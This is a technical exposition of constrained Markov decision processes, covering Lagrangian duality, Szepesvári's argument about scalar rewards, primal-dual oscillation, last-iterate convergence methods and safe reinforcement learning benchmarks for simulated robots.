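For a finite CMDP, strong duality follows from linear programming theory. There is also a direct argument, which makes the multiplier's meaning clear. With a single constraint, let $V^*(B)$ be the best expected reward within budget $B$.

Suppose one policy earns $V^*(B_1)$ within budget $B_1$ and another earns $V^*(B_2)$ within $B_2$. Mixing their occupancy measures in some proportion gives a policy whose reward and cost are mixed in the same proportion. The graph of $V^*$ therefore never falls below the straight line between two of its points, so $V^*$ is concave. At any budget $B$ inside the feasible range, some straight line touches the graph at $B$ and never falls below it. The slope of this line, $\lambda^*$, can't be negative because a larger budget never lowers the best reward.

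A policy with cost $k$ has reward at most $V^*(k)$, which is at most $V^*(B) + \lambda^*(k - B)$. The policy's reward plus $\lambda^*(B-k)$ is therefore at most $V^*(B)$. This holds for every policy, so the dual function at $\lambda^*$ is no higher than the constrained optimum. It is also never lower, so the two are equal.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used this kind of argument for problems whose states and actions may be continuous. They assumed that the rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The zero duality gap is not obvious, because reward and cost are not concave functions of the action probabilities. The problem becomes convex only when it is restated in terms of occupancy measures.

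Agents with many states usually store their policies in a neural network, which can only approximate some policies. Paternain and colleagues showed that this makes little difference if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, it can match that policy's occupancy measure to within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent looks further ahead. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total error is at most 0.1.

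Slater's condition rules out budgets that are only just feasible. Suppose an agent chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1, for a reward of $a$ and a cost of $a^2$, with a budget of 0. The only feasible choice is $a = 0$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ of at least 1/2, the agent maximises $a - \lambda a^2$ by choosing $a = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is above 0. The agent exceeds the budget at every finite multiplier because the best reward within budget $B$ is $\sqrt{B}$, whose slope at 0 is infinite. Beutler and Ross noted that such cases exist in their model, which also allowed a continuum of actions, and that the Lagrangian method can't handle them. In a finite CMDP, the graph of $V^*$ has finitely many straight pieces, so a finite multiplier exists whenever the problem is feasible.

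In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proved that a pair of linear programs for undiscounted total costs has no duality gap under suitable conditions. A gap can exist when the designer does not know the transition probabilities and wants a worst-case guarantee. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The gap is generally positive and disappears if the interval shrinks to a point. The concavity argument can fail here because different policies may have different worst-case transition probabilities, so values are no longer linear in a single set of occupancy measures.

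### What the price measures

The multiplier is the slope of $V^*$ at the budget, or how much more the agent could earn per extra unit of budget. In the workshop, when the machine starts out good, the best earnings rise in a straight line from 14 with no repairs to 16 with 0.4 expected discounted repairs, so the slope is $2/0.4 = 5$. For budgets above 0.4, the slope is zero because the owner already repairs the machine whenever it is worn.

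At a price of 5 per repair, the owner is indifferent between repairing a worn machine and leaving it worn. Running a worn machine forever is worth 2. A repair costs 5 today and provides a good machine tomorrow, which is worth 14 to an owner who makes no further repairs. Tomorrow's value counts for half as much today, so repairing is worth 7 minus 5, which is also 2. The budget implies this price without the owner having to say what a repair is worth in earnings.

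The right penalty per repair depends on how quickly the machine wears out as well as on the owner's wishes. Suppose a good machine wore out on only a quarter of the days it ran, instead of half. A good machine that the owner never repaired would then be worth 16.4, and the penalty that made repairing and running equally good would rise to 6.2. An agent that still used a penalty of 5 would repair every worn machine, and its expected repairs would be 0.22, over the budget of 0.2. The constrained problem is still stated the same way after the change, but the weighted reward has to be recalculated.

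Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple formula connects a weight to the final policy's cost. This also poses a problem for Bowling and colleagues' view that a goal should be stated before anything is said about the environment, since a designer can state the budget in advance but not the weight that matches it.

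### The delivery robot at every price

The delivery robot earns 10 at a cost of 1 for driving fast, and 4 at no cost for driving slowly. Its budget is 0.5. If it drives fast with probability $q$, its Lagrangian is

$$L(q,\lambda) = 4 + 6q + \lambda(0.5 - q).$$

This is linear in $q$, so one of the two pure choices always gives the maximum. The dual function is

$$d(\lambda) = \max(10 - \lambda,\; 4) + 0.5\lambda.$$

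| Price of a unit of cost | Policies that maximise the Lagrangian | Dual function | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | Always fast | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | Every policy | 7 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 | Always slow | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | Always slow | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The lowest bound is 7, at a multiplier of 6, and the best feasible policy also earns 7 by tossing a fair coin. Strong duality therefore holds, and the dual problem gives the right optimal value but not the right policy. At any multiplier below 6, the robot always drives fast and incurs twice the cost that the operator allows. Above 6, it always drives slowly and earns 4. At 6, driving fast is worth 10 minus 6, the same as driving slowly, so all policies tie, including the one that always drives fast.

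Beutler and Ross showed that, in general, the cost of the optimal policy never rises as the multiplier increases, but it can jump from above the budget to below it at a critical value. Their mixture combines a policy that is optimal just below the critical value with one that is optimal just above it. They obtained the two policies as limits from either side, which ensures that both choose well in every state. This matters because two policies that merely tie on their long-run averages can do worse when mixed.

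### Corners and edges

A graph with cost on the horizontal axis, reward on the vertical axis and a point for every policy helps show why the tie occurs. For the robot, these points form the straight line from (0, 4) to (1, 10). Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in any finite discounted MDP with several rewards, the achievable totals form a convex polytope, and deterministic policies achieve all of its corners. Their proof assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in each state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same geometry for long-run averages.

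Maximising reward minus $\lambda$ times cost amounts to sliding a line of slope $\lambda$ upwards until it is about to leave the polytope. The line usually leaves at a corner. If $\lambda$ equals the slope of an edge, the line leaves along the whole edge, and every policy on that edge ties for the maximum.

The budget is a vertical line, and the constrained optimum is the highest achievable point on or to the left of it. If the budget is tight, this point is where the line crosses the upper boundary. The crossing is usually partway along an edge, because the boundary has only finitely many corners. The only multiplier that makes this point optimal is the slope of that edge, and the same multiplier makes the over-budget end of the edge optimal too.

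A weighted sum works if the budget falls on a corner. Suppose the robot can also drive at a medium speed, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, always driving at medium speed is optimal, and any multiplier strictly between 4 and 8 makes it the only best policy. But if the operator raises the budget to 0.6, the best policy is to drive fast on a fifth of deliveries and at medium speed on the rest. This policy maximizes the weighted sum only when the multiplier is 4, and then it ties with always driving fast.

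The common warning that weighted sums miss good policies in "concave" regions of the trade-off between objectives holds if the agent may use only deterministic policies. Suppose medium speed earns 5 instead of 8. Neither of the other speeds is better on both reward and cost, but no multiplier makes medium speed the best choice, because it beats driving slowly only at multipliers below 2 and driving fast only at multipliers above 10. A robot that may randomise loses nothing, because tossing a coin between driving slowly and driving fast earns 7 at the same expected cost as medium speed.

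A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one of the Pareto-optimal deterministic policies isn't optimal for any weighted sum. For policies that may randomise, they credit a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues with showing that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights. Paternain and colleagues similarly write that weights and budgets trace out the same trade-offs. Neither result implies that the chosen weights have only one optimal policy, and a weighted sum can't single out a point inside an edge of the Pareto boundary.

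Qiu and colleagues therefore call weighted sums less controllable and prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation. This method measures how far each objective falls short of its best possible value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. The robot's reward falls short of its maximum by $6(1-q)$, and its cost exceeds its minimum by $q$. With weights of 1 and 6, the larger of $6(1-q)$ and $6q$ is smallest when $q$ is 0.5, so the coin toss is the only solution. Tchebycheff scalarisation produces a single number, but it does so by applying a nonlinear formula to the expected totals. The result is not the expected total of a reward that the agent receives along the way, which is what Sutton's hypothesis concerns.

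### Szepesvári's argument

In his 2020 post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári applied these facts to Sutton's claim. He began with an appealing but flawed argument that constraints add nothing except the work of finding the optimal multipliers. These multipliers look like the correct rates for converting several rewards into one, so once they are known, solving an ordinary MDP with the combined reward should be enough.

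Szepesvári calls this the "scalarization fallacy". The combined reward defines an ordinary MDP, so a solver may return a deterministic policy that maximises the combined reward even when the constrained problem has no deterministic optimum. The constrained optimum also maximises the combined reward, but so do infinitely many other policies whenever that optimum has to randomise.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, by Roijers and colleagues, which Szepesvári discusses, proves that if the user's preference is a weighted sum of the objectives, then for any choice of weights some deterministic policy is optimal, even when the agent may randomise. The survey adds that this fails for more general preferences in which more of each objective is better. Someone who uses only weighted sums therefore never has a reason to randomise, whereas someone with a budget often does.

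Szepesvári explains the extra optimal policies by comparing the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so "always rock" is a best reply. But if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper and win every time. Alice has to choose uniformly at random to prevent Bob from exploiting her strategy.

In the constrained problem, the agent is in Alice's position, and Bob sets the multiplier. When the multiplier is 6, always driving fast gives a Lagrangian of 7, the same as tossing a coin. If Bob raises the multiplier to 10, the Lagrangian of driving fast drops to 5, while that of the coin toss stays at 7. The optimal policy has to be a best reply to the multiplier, and it also has to leave Bob unable to lower the Lagrangian by changing the multiplier. A fixed weighted reward can be used to check only the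 first condition.

Szepesvári concludes that combining the rewards is not enough for problems with constraints on value. This conclusion applies to rewards on the original states and actions, and it leaves open whether adding information to the state could help.

### Whether a tie is harmless

A defender of the reward hypothesis might reply that the tie doesn't matter. The hypothesis says that goals can be thought of as maximising reward, and with a multiplier of 6, the right policy, the coin toss, does maximise the expected total of a scalar reward. Ordinary MDPs often have several optimal policies too, and nobody objects to that.

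Ties in an ordinary MDP are harmless because the tied policies are equally good by the designer's own standard. Here, though, the operator would reject a robot that always drives fast, even though it scores as well as any other on the weighted reward. An operator willing to accept one more unit of cost for every 6 units of reward would not mind the tie, but would have no use for a budget.

The reply would also make the hypothesis trivially true. If the right policy only had to be among the optimal ones, a reward of zero for every action would work for any goal, because it makes every policy optimal. The robot's weighted reward is hardly more informative, because with a weight of 6 both actions are worth exactly 4.

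The weighted reward also doesn't include the budget. The robot's Lagrange multiplier is 6 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, although the optimal probability of driving fast equals the budget. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the best policy depends on how often the agent starts on the left. The multiplier is 1 whenever the agent starts there with probability above 0.5, but the optimal probability of staying left ranges from just above 0 to 1. In both examples, problems with different solutions have the same weighted reward, so the reward alone isn't enough to recover the solution.

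Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two constraints. An agent moves among a central region and two outer regions. From the centre, it must go to one of the outer regions, and from there it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every region, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each.

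A weighted sum gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the centre and a reward equal to the region's weight for each step in an outer region. If both weights are below 1, the best policies return to the centre whenever they can and spend half the time there, which leaves too little for the outer regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that region and never leaves. If both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies are equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of a constrained problem are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. In this example, they call this a "tautology that provides no information about how to find the optimal policy".

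In their 2019 paper on the zero duality gap, the same four researchers described the constrained and dual problems as fundamentally equivalent. In 2021, they wrote that the constrained problem and its weighted version are not equivalent. The two statements are compatible because the best values are equal but the sets of best policies can differ. This difference matters to someone building an agent, who needs a policy.

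A defender of the reward hypothesis could add a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing a tied policy whose cost exactly equals the budget. Such a policy is optimal by Beutler and Ross's theorem, but the rule reintroduces the original constraint outside the reward.

The reply is more persuasive as a practical point, because the harm depends on how long the edge is. Li and colleagues show that, barring exceptional coincidences in the rewards and transition probabilities, the deterministic policies at the two ends of an edge differ in only one state. A weighted reward may then determine all of the agent's behaviour except one probability in one state. In a large MDP with many short edges, the two ends may have nearly the same cost, and a designer could use the end that is within budget. The robot's single edge is as long as possible, so choosing the wrong end is harmful.

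### Changing the weights in a loop

Szepesvári also concludes, in favour of scalar reward, that methods for a single reward can still be useful for constrained problems, as long as they improve the policy in small steps. An outer loop improves the policy using the current weights, while a faster inner loop keeps readjusting the weights. The inner loop raises the weight on a cost when the current policy exceeds the budget for that cost, and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

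Szepesvári warns that if the multiplier changes slowly and the policy adapts fully to each new value, the policy will keep switching between deterministic extremes. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 5.75 and changes after each round by the robot's cost minus 0.5. The robot drives fast at 5.75, which raises the multiplier to 6.25. It then drives slowly, which brings the multiplier back to 5.75, and the cycle repeats. No round uses the right policy, but over many rounds the robot drives fast half the time, with an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 0.5. Learning algorithms that adjust multipliers in this way have to deal with similar swings.

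Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) reach similar conclusions for a wider class of goals in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. The class includes constrained problems, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible. Despite the title, they prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies, and that knowing the optimal multipliers is not generally enough to recover the solution.

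They then show that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can be used as part of an algorithm for convex MDPs. They set up a game in which one player keeps choosing new rewards and the other finds a good policy for each. The average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the solution, and with suitable algorithms for the two players, the error after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

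*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates learning about the environment from handling the constraints. The agent first explores without any reward. It then uses the data to compute a good policy for one set of weights, runs that policy once to see how to change the weights, and repeats. It outputs a uniform mixture of all these policies. In small problems, the method needs about as much data as the best specialised algorithms, up to a factor of the number of steps in an episode.

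These results support reading the reward hypothesis as research advice, since progress on single-reward problems carries over to constrained ones. They don't support the claim that one reward is sufficient. All of these methods use a scalar reward at each step, but they account for the budget in the rule that changes the reward. When a method relies on averaging, its solution is a mixture of policies that were optimal for different rewards.

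## Learning under constraints in simulated control, 2005 to 2026

Linear programming solves a constrained problem exactly, but it requires every transition probability and uses one variable for each state-action pair. A simulated walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so it has infinitely many such pairs, and its designer usually has only a simulator to run, not a list of transition probabilities. Researchers therefore train a neural network policy by trial and error and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training.

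### The primal-dual algorithm

The usual method is the primal-dual algorithm, in which "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. With one cost and a budget $B$, each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ in the simulator and estimate its expected cost.
2. Improve the policy on the reward $r - \lambda_k c$, using a method for ordinary MDPs.
3. Raise the multiplier if the cost exceeded the budget, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost fell short:

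$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_k\left(V^{\pi_k}(c,\mu) - B\right)\right).$$

The step size $\eta_k$ sets how fast the multiplier moves.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this method to limit the torque, or twisting force, that simulated robots apply at their joints. Low torque prolongs the life of a motor. They limited the average torque over a whole run, but that average doesn't satisfy the recursion that agents use to estimate values. So they trained the policy on a discounted total of torque and adjusted the multiplier using the measured average.

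### The dispute over speeds

In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2005), Vivek Borkar proposed updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. The multiplier's step size shrinks relative to the policy's, so the policy has time to adapt fully while the multiplier stays nearly constant. Tessler and colleagues did the same. This separation is convenient because any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can update the policy.

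Szepesvári warns against this arrangement in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* because it makes the policy swing between extremes. He supports the warning with a simulation with one state and two actions. The agent takes one of the actions with probability $x$ and must minimise $x$ subject to $x \ge 1/2$. The Lagrangian, written here as a loss, is $x + \lambda(1/2 - x)$, and the solution is $x = 1/2$ with $\lambda = 1$.

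Szepesvári ran the updates twice. At step $k$, the step size was $1/k$ for the slow variable and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the fast one. When the policy was the slow variable, $x$ settled at its optimal value of 1/2, but the multiplier did not converge to its optimal value. When the multiplier was the slow variable, it settled at its optimal value, but $x$ kept swinging between its extremes.

To justify updating the policy slowly, Szepesvári pairs each policy with the multiplier value that is worst for it and seeks the policy that does best under that pairing. John Danskin's theorem states that, under certain conditions, an agent can find the right direction of improvement by treating the current multiplier as fixed. Small improvements on the current weighted reward therefore make progress, as long as the multiplier reaches its new worst-case value between them.

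The theorem requires the worst multiplier to be finite and positive and to vary smoothly with the policy. In a constrained problem, that multiplier is infinite for a policy that exceeds the budget and zero for one strictly within it. Szepesvári therefore used the theorem only to motivate the method. He had not seen a complete analysis of the method and listed a proof as an open problem. Even the successful run converged slowly, with oscillations he found worrying.

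Borkar argues that the multiplier converges, and it did in Szepesvári's simulation. Szepesvári disputes Borkar's further suggestion that the policy converges to the optimum.

Tessler and colleagues claim that their method converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, though it may not be the best such policy. They assume that every local minimum of the cost (a policy whose cost no small change can reduce) is feasible. This holds for a robot that can always reduce its torque to zero, but that robot could satisfy the constraint by never moving. Their proof also relies on standard theory for updates at two speeds that usually requires the fast variable's best response to change smoothly with the slow variable, but the delivery robot's best response jumps at a multiplier of 6.

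### Average policies and final policies

Averaging is the oldest remedy for the swings. The agent stores the policy from every round, then picks one at random and follows it. The standard guarantee for primal-dual methods is that this mixture policy's expected reward and cost approach those of the constrained optimum, even if the individual policies never converge.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and that the mixture satisfies the constraints only on average over the random pick. Suppose half of the delivery robot's stored policies always drive fast and half always drive slowly. If the operator happens to pick a fast one, the robot incurs twice the permitted cost on every delivery. Engineers usually deploy the policy from the last round, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

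In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when they averaged several training runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. The final policy depended on when training stopped.

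In a small MDP, the designer can average the occupancy measures of all the policies and convert the result into one stationary policy. This is difficult with a neural network because averaging its parameters does not average its behaviour. Moskovitz and colleagues tested both cases on a two-state problem where the reward and the cost were the same quantity and the agent could collect it at most half the time. Averaging worked when the agent stored its policy as a table but failed when it used a network.

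Since about 2022, researchers have therefore looked for last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy itself approaches the optimum.

### Rewarding randomness

One way to get this is entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for randomising. For an agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the entropy is $-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which is largest when $q$ is 1/2. If the bonus is $\tau$ times the entropy, the delivery robot's best response to a multiplier $\lambda$ is to drive fast with probability

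$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

When $\tau$ is 1, the robot drives fast with probability $q = 0.56$ at a multiplier of 5.75 and $q = 0.44$ at 6.25. Without the bonus, these probabilities are 1 and 0, which is why the multiplier cycled between the two values in the earlier example. With the bonus, the same rule, which adds the cost minus 0.5 each round, moves the multiplier from 5.75 to 5.81, then 5.86, and on towards 6, while $q$ approaches 0.5. The best response now changes gradually with the multiplier, so updating the multiplier only after the policy has fully adapted no longer causes cycling.

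The multiplier now depends on the budget. If the operator raises the budget to 0.6, the multiplier settles at about 5.59 instead of 6, and the right policy is the only best response to it. This still doesn't reduce the problem to a single fixed reward, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so it isn't a Markov reward.

The bonus slightly distorts the goal. With a budget of 1, the robot should always drive fast, but with $\tau = 1$ it drives slowly on about one delivery in 400. A smaller bonus reduces the distortion but makes the best response more sensitive to the multiplier. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the same update rule makes the robot's probability of driving fast alternate between about 0.85 and 0.15. Preventing this oscillation requires smaller multiplier steps as the bonus shrinks.

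In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) combine an entropy bonus for the policy with a quadratic term that regularises the multiplier. They update the policy and the multiplier at the same time and at comparable speeds, and prove that the final policy converges to the constrained optimum.

Lu and colleagues start from a two-loop method that nearly solves the regularised problem before each change in the multiplier. They prove that a single policy update per multiplier update is also enough. If the multiplier moves only a little, the old policy is close to the best response to the new multiplier, and one update keeps it close.

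Suppose the designer wants a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible and no budget exceeded by more than $\epsilon$. With $K$ policy updates per multiplier update, and a good enough initial policy, the total number of policy updates grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{2 + 3/2^K}.$$

The exponent is 3.5 when $K$ is 1 and 2.75 when $K$ is 2, and it approaches 2 as $K$ grows. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many updates with an exponent of 3.5, but 100 times as many with an exponent of 2. In experiments on small problems, the method approached the optimum without oscillating. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks for future work.

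### Optimistic updates

A different remedy changes the direction of each step. The delivery robot's Lagrangian can be rewritten as

$$L(q,\lambda) = 7 + (q - 0.5)(6 - \lambda).$$

The policy is updated to increase the product, and the multiplier is updated to reduce it. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. When $\eta$ is 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and the pair spirals outwards until $q$ reaches 0 or 1.

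An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the next gradient and bends the path towards the solution. Moskovitz and colleagues based ReLOAD on this idea and proved that its final policy converges when the problem is stated in terms of occupancy measures. They also proved that making only the policy's update or only the multiplier's update optimistic may not be enough. This is inconvenient because designers would prefer to change the multiplier's update and leave the policy's learning algorithm alone.

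As ReLOAD's multiplier converges, the agent trains on an almost constant reward, yet it still learns the right policy. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that this happens because the policy and the multiplier approach the saddle point together. A fixed weighted reward is still not enough, since an agent trained on the final reward from the start could end up with any of the policies that tie at the final multiplier.

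Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on five control tasks that made standard agents oscillate, with limits on height, speed or torque. The score was the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD had a higher average score at the end of training than every alternative, including agents trained with a fixed multiplier. They estimated that multiplier by averaging the ones that standard agents had learned, so it may not have been exactly optimal. On the walking task, ReLOAD's agent learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied the height limit and still earned reward.

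### Penalties that grow with the excess

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the budget. With one cost and a penalty strength $\rho$, it is

$$L_\rho(\pi,\lambda) = V^{\pi}(r,\mu) - \frac{\rho}{2}\max\left(0,\; V^{\pi}(c,\mu) - B + \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\rho}.$$

For the delivery robot at a multiplier of 6, this equals $7 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}(q-0.5)^2$ when $q$ is close to 0.5. The coin toss is the single best policy, whereas all policies tie under the ordinary Lagrangian.

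In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) alternate between nearly maximising this function and updating the multiplier. If $\rho$ is 20 and the multiplier starts at 0, their rule makes the robot drive fast with probability 0.8, then 0.65, then 0.575. The excess over the budget halves each round, so the policy approaches the budget without oscillating around it.

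The tie disappears because the objective is no longer the expected total of a fixed reward. The formula squares an expected total, so the agent's training reward at each step depends on how far its current policy is from the budget. Szepesvári had called augmented Lagrangians a standard way to stabilise such problems in 2020, and noted that Krishnamurthy, Martin and Vázquez-Abad had explored a similar algorithm in 2003.

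The table compares guarantees for the final policy in small MDPs, mostly as Lu and colleagues report them. The update counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Constraints | Policy updates for error $\epsilon$ | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy bonus | One | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Every state must be a possible start |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic updates | One | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | Every state must be a possible start, and the constants may be unbounded |
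| Moskovitz and colleagues, optimistic updates | Several | Not specified | No guarantee for neural networks |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | Several | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Every state must be a possible start |
| Lu and colleagues, entropy bonus (October 2026) | Several | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | Needs a good initial policy |

The requirement that every state be a possible start is hard to meet in practice. For example, a walking robot would sometimes have to start in the middle of a fall.

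### Control benchmarks

These guarantees don't extend to the large neural networks that control simulated robots, so researchers rely on benchmarks to compare methods. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, an influential benchmark in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur costs when they touch hazards. One of its baselines, PPO-Lag, adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. Another, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), restricts each policy update to try to satisfy the constraints even during training.

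Many researchers now use Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. On its continuous control tasks, Lu and colleagues report that their augmented Lagrangian method performs about as well as PPO-Lag and CPO, which they describe as heavily engineered. Their method has a stronger guarantee in small problems, but it has not yet shown a clear advantage in large ones.

A constrained benchmark can be too easy if its limits are very tight or very loose, because either the cost or the reward then dominates and a fixed weight comes close to solving the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in the Real-World RL Suite, a set of constrained tasks, were extreme enough to avoid oscillations, so they assembled five tasks of their own.

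In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest why multipliers are unstable in large problems. The agent has to estimate the cost of its policy, and its estimates are poor early in training, so the multiplier responds to the wrong costs. Each change in the multiplier shifts the policy toward different actions, which makes training even less stable. Most agents also draw their actions from a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

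Cheng and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several separate options. But guiding the refinement with an ordinary Lagrangian made the instability worse, because each step follows the slope of the Lagrangian, and inaccurate estimates make that slope erratic. An augmented Lagrangian makes the slope smoother near the budget.

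They compared their method with five others on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on tasks with speed limits in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their agent satisfied the cost limit on every task and earned competitive rewards. On two button-pressing tasks and a running task, several primal-dual agents earned fairly high rewards but greatly exceeded the cost limit. A method that confines the agent to states it estimates to be safe had low costs but also low rewards.

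The comparison also suggests that the improvement in these experiments depended on combining the augmented Lagrangian with the diffusion policy. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to soft actor-critic, a standard agent that draws its actions from a bell curve, did not consistently improve the results. The diffusion policy was unstable with an ordinary Lagrangian.

Cheng and colleagues also state that the quadratic term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is doubtful, because they apply the term to each action's expected cost, not to the policy's average cost. With a positive multiplier, the term is zero only for actions whose expected cost equals the budget, so it can change the proportions in which an optimal policy mixes low-cost and high-cost actions.

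### Setting limits or tuning weights

Tessler and colleagues compared two ways of specifying behaviour by training six simulated robots to move forward with average torque limited to 25%. Some agents had a fixed penalty weight throughout training, and others learned the multiplier. The table gives each agent's average torque, followed by its reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned multiplier |
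|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No single penalty weight suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, but so strong for the half-cheetah that it earned no reward. The learned multiplier kept every robot within the limit or less than two percentage points above it, without a separate search for each robot.

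The learned multiplier did not always produce a good policy. With no penalty, the walker satisfied the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the learned multiplier. The ant left well over a third of its torque allowance unused. Training with fixed weights is also unreliable. In theory, a heavier penalty never increases the best policy's torque use, but the swimmer used more torque with a tiny weight (37.4%) than with none.

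Roy and colleagues made a broader case for constraints in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using tasks relevant to video game characters. They argued that designers can specify wanted and unwanted behaviour more easily by setting constraints and letting the algorithm find the weights than by repeatedly adjusting a reward. Ramirez and colleagues extended the argument to deep learning in general in *Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025). One familiar reason they gave is that there may be no penalty weight that yields the constrained optimum.

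A designer who uses constraints still has to choose the limits. A torque limit of 25% is no less arbitrary than a weight of 0.1 unless the designer knows something about the motors. Limits can also be impossible to satisfy or too loose to have any effect, whereas every weight defines a problem with a solution. A designer who knows how much reward a unit of cost is worth should use that weight.

A limit is usually easier to choose well than a weight on the cost. It is in the units of the cost, so an engineer can take it from a motor's specification and check afterwards whether the robot satisfied it. The right weight also depends on the units of the reward and on how the robot moves. With a limit, the designer still has to tune how fast the multiplier changes, and Lu and colleagues warn that the usual primal-dual method is sensitive to such settings.

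Designers can also wait until after training to choose the limit. In his notes on the literature, Szepesvári describes a 2019 method by Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind that gives the neural network the limit as an input, so that one trained agent can follow a range of limits. This change also reduced oscillations.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Designers who find it hard to state a limit may still be able to show the agent acceptable behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and some researchers have adapted it to infer constraints. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. For example, if drivers in a hurry never take an obvious shortcut, a ban on it would explain their behaviour.

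Early methods usually assumed that the designer knew the demonstrators' reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes this assumption and introduces a method that is guaranteed to produce safe policies. The method uses the fact that the expected cost of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their expected costs. Suppose one safe driver has expected costs of 0.2 for speeding and 0.6 for harsh braking, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. An equal mixture of their policies has an expected cost of 0.4 for each, which must also be within the limits, whatever they are.

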